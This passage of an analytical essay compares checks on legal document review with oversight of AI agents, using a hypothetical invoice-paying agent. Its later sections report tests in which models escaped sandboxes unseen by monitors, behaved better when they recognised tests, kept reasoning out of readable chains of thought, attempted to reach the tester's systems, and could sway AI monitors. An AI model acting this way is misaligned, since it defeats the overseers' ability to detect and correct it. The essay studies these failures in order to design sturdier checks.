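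The wholesaler is too small for a regulator to assign it an evaluator, but its trade association could assign one. The association could collect a fee from every member that uses a payment agent, choose each member's evaluator by lot, and re-check one in five evaluations. Suppliers should have seats on the committee that runs this, because the association's members are the companies being checked.

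### People who were harmed, customers and rivals

Unlike most evaluators, a supplier that sues the wholesaler has a loss of its own and a judge who can order the wholesaler to produce its agent's logs. It also knows some of the facts, because it can compare its invoices with the payments it received. But if the agent took $5 off each of 50 invoices, the supplier lost only $250, which is too little for a lawyer to take the case. If the agent did the same to 2,000 suppliers, the total would be $500,000, which might justify a joint lawsuit, but the suppliers would first have to discover that it had happened to all of them.

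New EU product liability rules, which Constantin reports will start on December 9, help some victims. The rules count software as a product and impose strict liability, so a victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The LinkedIn subscribers faced a harder test. But only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damage to personal property or loss of private data. A flour mill that the wholesaler underpaid would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

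Hugging Face has records from its own servers and engineers who understand AI agents, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI for every fact. Most other victims of an agent will be less well equipped, like the flour mill.

A developer's customers have some leverage if they spend a lot. The wholesaler probably can't negotiate with the company that trained its agent's model, but a bank with 50,000 users might make test results a condition of its contract. The EU also gives companies that build products on someone else's model a formal right to complain about the developer to the Commission's AI Office. These companies see how the model behaves in daily use, so their complaints could lead the Commission to use its powers on a problem it wouldn't have found itself.

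Rivals have the skill and money to test each other's products, and they gain if a competitor's agent proves unsafe. A rival's bias needn't disqualify its evidence if someone neutral checks it, just as the plaintiffs' interest didn't disqualify theirs in *Da Silva Moore*. The bigger weakness is that rivals may stay quiet about faults they share. If every developer leaves most of its internal traffic unmonitored, none has much reason to accuse the others of it. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about becoming one of its evaluators. A company that has suffered a break-in by a competitor's agents has good reason to take the work seriously.

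### Using a second AI as the opponent

Even a well-funded challenger may not have enough people to read an agent's logs, or may not understand what the agent did. AI could supply the labor. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training two models to argue opposite answers to a question in front of a human judge who knows less than either. Each model gets a reward for winning. They hoped that lies would be harder to maintain than to expose, so the honest side would usually win.

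The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each picture, while the two debaters saw the whole picture and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them.

Later experiments used language models and real disputes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI advisers or a conversation with one. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10% overall, but how much it helped varied with their prior beliefs. The gain was 15.2% for people who began with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for skeptics.

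*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, is less encouraging. They had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and rated the players on chess's Elo scale. At a 400-point gap, where the stronger player in chess would be expected to score about 91%, they estimated that the overseer would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 10% of the time in a game about finding malicious code that the stronger model had hidden. Checking an agent's logs for concealed harm resembles the code game more than debate.

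The wholesaler's suppliers could use a simple form of the idea. For each payment in a sample, one model would argue that it was fraudulent or short, another would defend it, and the suppliers' expert would decide. The first model might point out that the supplier's bank details changed two days before the payment. The second could answer that the request came from the supplier's usual email address. Neither model can settle the question from the log, because a fraudster may have taken over that address, but the expert would know from the exchange which supplier to call.

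An AI opponent therefore helps with knowledge and cost, but it can't make the wholesaler release the log, and winning the debate doesn't oblige the wholesaler to do anything. A supplier, an expert with a contract or a regulator still has to bring the complaint.

### Checks that have to come first

A judge can order a party to redo a bad search, but a court order can't undo an agent's payment to a fraudster, its deletion of the only copy of a file or its break-in at another company.

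Legal challenges are also slow. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, the AI Office's requests became public in October, and a formal investigation may not open until January. That is quick for a regulator, but in six months the wholesaler's agent, at 5,000 payments a day, would make about 900,000 payments.

Testing a finished product shortly before its release can also be too late. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, an escape that happened months earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the timing supports it.

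Which checks have to come first depends on what the agent could do that nobody can reverse.

| Check | Complete it before |
|---|---|
| Outsiders try to get out of the sealed test environment | The developer tests a model that can attack other systems |
| An outside evaluator reviews the risk assessment | The developer's own staff put the model to work |
| An auditor reconstructs a trial payment from the log alone | The agent handles real invoices |
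| The monitor catches enough planted forgeries | The agent can send money without a clerk |
| The operator names someone outside the project who can stop the agent | The agent can send money without a clerk |

Other checks can or must wait until the agent is running. An outsider can't read a random sample of unflagged cases until the agent has produced some, and small underpayments are easy to repay once someone finds them. Requiring every check before the agent starts would also prove Sacks right about cost. A reasonable dividing line is whether the operator has enough money to put the harm right.

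A delay can sometimes make an irreversible act reversible. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, which would also give outside evaluators time to object. The wholesaler could hold the first payment to any changed bank account for two days while a clerk calls the supplier on the old number. At 600 changes a year, the clerk would make two or three calls each working day, and one of them would have saved the $4,200.

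## When the party or the machine works against the check

A clerk who calls a supplier on the number already on file gets an answer that neither a fraudster nor the agent controls. Most checks on document review lack that protection. The producing party's own lawyers label the training documents, decide when to stop the review and usually measure the result, so a party with something to hide has many chances to influence the check.

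TAR software scores a document the same way whether or not anyone plans to test the result, so any gaming comes from the people who use it. An AI agent may be different, because it can sometimes detect that it is being tested and change its behavior. Courts have years of experience with dishonest parties, but they have never had to deal with software that does this.

### How a party can tilt a review

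Guha and colleagues looked for weak points in TAR by asking what a dishonest user could do, as security researchers do with software. Their running example is a real patent lawsuit in which nobody used TAR. Qualcomm sued Broadcom, which argued that Qualcomm had given up its patent rights by taking part in an industry standards group, the Joint Video Team. Qualcomm denied taking part. At trial, Broadcom revealed that Qualcomm had failed to produce 21 emails sent from the group's mailing list to a Qualcomm employee. Later searches found thousands more relevant documents.

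Suppose Qualcomm had used TAR, and Broadcom had made two requests, one for documents about the video group and one for documents about patent filings. If 100,000 documents matched the patent request, the 21 emails would make up 0.02% of all responsive documents. Software trained on both requests together would have hardly any examples of the emails to learn from and might miss every one. If it found everything else, its recall would still be 99.98%.

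A party could do this by accident, since training separate software for each request costs more, or deliberately, by combining a dangerous request with a large harmless one. Generous labeling can have the same effect. If the lawyers mark every marginal technical paper as responsive, the software will keep finding technical papers, and the opponent will have to sort through them.

Guha and colleagues think something similar happened in a lawsuit over airline fares. The test figures were 85% recall and 58% precision, but only 16.7% of the 3.5 million documents the plaintiffs received were responsive. That left them about 2.9 million irrelevant documents to get through. The figures don't show whether anyone intended this.

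Stopping early can also hide a document. In a small simulation, Guha and colleagues gave the software one email chain from the video group and used it to search for the notes of a group meeting among 1,329 irrelevant emails. The software classified the notes as irrelevant with high confidence until someone had labeled about 400 documents, so a party that stopped at 300 would have missed the notes. But the software was very simple, and commercial products may do better. Guha and colleagues also cite a simulation by Cormack and Grossman in which CAL found most of the documents on every part of a mixed request, but Guha and colleagues want more tests before treating the problem as solved.

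A party's last opportunity to work against the check is the choice of what to measure. In *Epic v. Apple*, the plaintiffs complained that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of a single automatic email. They argued that Apple could report recall above 75% while finding only 57% of everything else. Their arithmetic is correct. If the other 1.6 million documents were 57% of everything else, there would be 2.8 million such documents in all. Adding the 2.2 million emails brings the total to 5 million, of which Apple would have found 3.8 million, or 76%. The plaintiffs could rely on a specific term, because the parties had agreed to leave large groups of automatic messages out of the calculation.

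| How a party could tilt the review | What could give it away |
|---|---|
| Labels responsive documents too narrowly | A random sample of rejected documents |
| Trains one model on a large request and a small one | Separate recall figures for each request |
| Labels marginal documents as responsive | High reported recall but few useful documents |
| Starts with an unrepresentative batch and stops early | Recall that differs widely between types of document |
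| Counts near-identical documents | A count of duplicates and automatic messages |

Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse is possible but "narrower than expected", which is somewhat too reassuring. Most of these methods require deliberate wrongdoing, which judges can already punish, and an opponent can question witnesses about missing documents. But a penalty won't deter a party that expects to avoid it. Guha and colleagues write that sanctions remain rare, perhaps because nobody can reliably measure whether a party has complied. They also admit that a deliberate trick usually looks the same as a mistake.

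Separate recall figures would expose a search that missed most of several hundred emails, but probably not one that missed 21 emails among millions of documents.

### A procedure in which lying doesn't pay

*Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) proposes a procedure intended not to depend on the producing party's honesty. The producing party gives every document to a trusted third party, such as the court or the company that hosts its email, and then states which documents are responsive. The third party calculates which other documents the requesting party has to see to verify that claim, without judging relevance itself.

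Suppose software ranks 1,000 documents from most to least likely to be responsive, and only the top 100 are actually responsive.

| What the producing party claims | What the requesting party sees | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 are responsive (true) | 1 to 101 | It confirms that 101 is irrelevant, and the check ends |
| Only 1 to 80 are responsive | 1 to 81 | It objects to 81, the court agrees, and it gets all 1,000 |
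| 1 to 100 except number 50 | All 1,000 | The claim doesn't fit a single dividing line |

An honest party discloses one irrelevant document, number 101, and this proves that 900 are irrelevant, because if there is a clean dividing line, everything below an irrelevant document must be irrelevant too. A party that hides even one responsive document has to disclose the entire collection. In the second row, document 81 turns out to be responsive, so no document has been confirmed as irrelevant and the true line could be anywhere further down. The requesting party therefore gets everything.

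Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan prove that honesty is the party's best strategy and that no procedure can guarantee delivery of every responsive document while revealing fewer irrelevant ones. The second result holds on the ranked line because a requesting party that never saw document 101 couldn't tell whether the responsive documents ended at 100 or 101. Real software compares documents on thousands of features instead of one score, so the boundary between responsive and irrelevant documents becomes a surface, and many more documents may lie next to it.

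The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The party has to hand every document to the third party. This duty is easier to enforce than a duty to hand over only the relevant ones, because a lawyer can't excuse an omission by saying the document didn't seem relevant. But a party could still leave out an employee's phone. Both sides must also be able to recognize a responsive document, and a court must settle disagreements. The least realistic assumption is that a clean line separates responsive documents from irrelevant ones, since rankings in real lawsuits always mix the two to some extent.

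### When the ranking contains mistakes

A sequel, *Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), drops the assumption that a cut-off can perfectly separate responsive documents from irrelevant ones. The third party instead finds the cut-off that best fits the producing party's labels. The requesting party sees everything above the cut-off and everything the producing party called responsive. The third party then sends it a random selection of the remaining documents, with fewer chosen further below the cut-off. If the requesting party finds a responsive document in that selection that the producing party had called irrelevant, and the court agrees, the requesting party sees the whole batch.

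The document in place *i* below the cut-off has a chance of *c*/*i* of being in the selection, or certainty where *c*/*i* is above 1. The number *c* is (2 + 2*e*/*k*) × ln(1/δ), where *e* is how many of the party's labels fall on the wrong side of the cut-off, *k* is how many extra errors the procedure tolerates, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For the 1,000 ranked documents, with an honest party and δ at 1%, the formula gives:

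| Documents on the wrong side | Tolerance *k* | Documents sent from below the cut-off, on average | Guaranteed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 51 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | about 320 | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | about 90 | 81% |

Ten misplaced documents in 1,000 therefore make the check about six times as intrusive. The parties can reduce the intrusion by tolerating more errors, but this weakens the guarantee.

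The requesting party can also still miss a single crucial document. If the software ranks that document 500 places below the cut-off and every other document falls on the correct side, the requesting party has only a 1.8% chance of seeing it. The guarantee still holds, because recall is still 99%. A producing party that knew the ranking in advance would know which documents it could most safely hide.

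Dong and colleagues tested their procedure on two of the Enron requests from the 2009 TREC trials. They compared it with having the producing party show its opponent every document its reviewers read. The version of their procedure that disclosed the least cut the number of irrelevant documents disclosed by up to 75% and lowered recall by at most 10%.

Even so, it would reveal many irrelevant documents. For the request about prepay transactions, the reviewers read up to 30,000 documents, and the whole collection had only 2,154 responsive ones. The crude method would reveal at least 27,800 irrelevant documents, and a 75% cut would leave about 7,000. Few companies would agree to that when judges ask them for a random sample of only 300. The simulated producing party was also honest, so the experiment measures how much the check reveals, not how well it detects dishonesty. The proofs cover a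 single batch of documents, not a complete CAL review.

### Could an operator use such a procedure?

The wholesaler could meet the first assumption more easily than a company in a lawsuit, because it can set up its systems to copy each of the agent's actions to an outside firm as it happens, before anyone knows what a later check will look for. A company in a lawsuit has to gather old files from dozens of employees who may have reasons to get rid of some.

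The dividing line is a bigger difficulty. Suppose the outside firm holds the suppliers' invoices and the bank's payment records. It can rank the payments by how much less the agent paid than the supplier billed, but it can also skip the procedure, list every shortfall and ask the wholesaler to explain each one. To find fraud, the firm would have to rank payments by how suspicious they look, and a well-made forgery looks like an ordinary invoice. The harmful payments could be scattered throughout the ranking, in which case the procedure would disclose the most information and provide its weakest guarantee.

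The threat of losing privacy also works only on someone who has privacy to lose. It could stop the wholesaler from lying about underpayments, but it wouldn't affect a fraudster, and there is no reason to expect it to affect the agent.

The wholesaler could still borrow two features. Someone else could keep a complete copy of the records, and a rule could let the outsider read everything if a sample exposes one false statement. The wholesaler's main suppliers could write both into their contracts.

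### When the agent can tell it is being checked

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. In May 2026 it published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how oversight could weaken as models improve. On December 2 it published test results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

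In one experiment, AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. *AI Has Learned "Mental Arithmetic"* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without setting off an alarm. It gives figures of below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only by a code name.

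AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. This undermines ordinary testing. Suppose an agent cuts corners in 1% of its real cases, but recognizes 80% of test cases as tests and does those properly. A tester who runs 1,000 test cases will see it cut corners about twice instead of ten times, and will put the rate at 0.2%. Running 10,000 cases won't help, because the tester will see about 20 instances and get the same wrong rate with more confidence.

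Lawyers who measured TAR on a random sample never had to worry that the software would recognize the test. They did worry about people, which is why the lawyer in the *Broiler Chicken* check doesn't know which pile each document came from. With agents, the agent itself must not know it is being tested, and the tester may not know which clues would reveal the test.

Agents can also mistake real work for a test, as Anthropic's models seem to have done when they took real companies' systems for a simulation. An agent that behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real may behave badly in an obvious test and well at work. A tester therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that the true rate of bad behavior is higher than the measured one.

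### Reasoning that nobody can read

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that reading this reasoning can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions. If the wholesaler's agent wrote that a new bank account looked suspicious but that paying on time mattered more, a monitor could stop the payment.

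Models are getting better at solving hard problems without writing out their reasoning. According to ifeng, AISI gave models math problems and didn't let them write down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model. A monitor can therefore no longer assume that an agent must write down a complicated plan in order to form one, although solving a problem silently isn't the same as concealing something.

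Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied at OpenAI what makes models harder to monitor. They found that models that predict text better in their initial training also reason better without writing their reasoning down, and that some changes to a model's internal design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text that other models wrote can both make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. Most of these causes are ordinary ways of building a better model, so monitoring can get harder without developers doing anything unusual or careless.

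OpenAI reported contrary evidence in March 2026. Leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, and further training after the initial stage made them worse at it. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding about reinforcement learning, though the effect may depend on the kind of training. But the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as reporting that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did.

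Developers may be able to reverse some of this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a final stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning other training had made harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in every case. The result is encouraging, but someone still has to show that the method works on the largest models without making them less useful.

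For now, the wholesaler should treat an agent's reasoning the way a judge treats a party's description of its own search. If the reasoning admits misconduct, that is strong evidence, but the lack of an admission proves little. The reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, as happened when Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated and Anthropic's monitor was misled.

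Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. For the $4,200 payment, missing reasoning would do limited damage to accountability, because the log would still record what the agent did and whose email it acted on. The reasoning matters more when investigators have to find out whether an agent misunderstood an instruction or ignored it.

### How much of this happens outside tests

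A skeptic could accept these results and still doubt that they matter much for an agent that pays invoices. AISI told the models to attempt the escape and used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. In the experiments on written reasoning, the models were also following explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how often they hide anything in ordinary use.

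Earlier evidence also supports the skeptic. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a previous AISI report, models could deliberately do badly on a test when prompted to, but AISI had no evidence that they did so unprompted.

A test can also provoke the behavior it detects. AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. A person given an impossible assignment might also look for shortcuts, but real work includes such assignments too. For example, an agent may have instructions to pay every invoice by Friday when an order is missing from the wholesaler's files.

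The skeptics are probably right that deliberate concealment is rare today, but nobody has a good estimate, because successful concealment is less likely to be counted. AISI warns that its figures for cheating in its own tests are lower bounds, since its monitor may miss some cases. It also concedes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that researchers have a poor understanding of how well many monitoring methods work.

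The wholesaler doesn't need to settle the question, because most precautions against an agent that reacts to checks also work against fraudsters and dishonest employees, who are more likely opponents than its agent.

### When agents pick up habits from one another

An agent that works in a team reads other agents' messages and results. If one agent skips the check on new bank details and nobody objects, others may treat skipping it as normal. If they copy it, even agents built on different models would make the same mistake.

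Copying would also make a random sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose the wholesaler has 20 teams of agents and an auditor reads 300 cases, 15 from each team, and finds no errors. If cases from the same team are no more alike than cases from different teams, the error rate is probably below 1%. Statisticians adjust for similarity by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per team and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 15 cases per team and ρ at 0.5, the divisor is 8. The 300 cases then give only as much information as about 38 independent ones, and finding no errors can only rule out error rates above roughly 8%.

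The auditor should therefore read fewer cases from each team and cover more teams. If the auditor finds a bad case, they should next look at the agents that had read the responsible agent's work.

### Which checks survive

Several of the methods that lawyers developed for TAR assume that the machine will behave the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

| Method in document review | If the machine reacts to checks |
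|---|---|
| A test on a labeled sample before use | The agent may do better in the test than at work |
| A written explanation of each decision | The agent may leave out what matters |
| Disclosure of the prompt | Still shows what people asked for, but not what the agent did |
| A random sample of what the machine rejected | Still works if the agent can't predict the sample or alter the record |
| A blind second reading by a person | Still works if the person can check facts outside the log |
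| Penalties for a false certificate | Still affect the lawyer or manager, but not the agent |

Random checks are hardest to evade when someone chooses the cases after the work is finished, because the agent can't know during the work which cases will be checked. If the wholesaler's auditor draws last week's cases by lot every Monday, the checked payments are ordinary ones, with nothing to mark them as tests. Planted forgeries are weaker in this respect because the agent may recognize them. The wholesaler still needs them to find out how much its monitor misses, but it should compare the agent's behavior on them with its behavior on the cases drawn by lot. A large difference would suggest that the agent can tell them apart.

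The evidence also has to be kept where the agent can't change it. A log the agent can edit is like files the producing party can still delete. The wholesaler should send a copy of each entry to storage the agent has no permission to change, and the auditor should get payment records directly from the bank. AISI learned of the model that ran code on an outside service from a security alert in AISI's own systems. The model's actions triggered the alert, so detection didn't depend on what the model wrote.

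Using a different model is not enough to keep the monitor separate from the agent. AISI notes that using one advanced AI agent to monitor another is now typical. If the two can exchange messages, the monitored agent may persuade the monitor that an unusual payment is fine. The monitor should see the agent's actions but be unable to receive arguments addressed to it, although a clever email in the log could still influence it.

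Developers also have to be careful when they train an agent not to repeat what a monitor flagged, because the agent can learn to avoid the flag instead. One of the three models that Bakker and Anwar repaired had become harder to monitor because its training had penalized it for what a monitor detected. Lawyers take a similar precaution with TAR when they keep the control set out of the training documents, since software trained on its own test can pass without having improved. A developer could reserve one monitor for measurement and never train the agent on its results.

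The wholesaler also needs limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. If the $5,000 limit is only in the agent's instructions, the agent can disobey it. But a larger payment will fail if the wholesaler's bank enforces the limit, whether or not the agent thinks anyone is watching.
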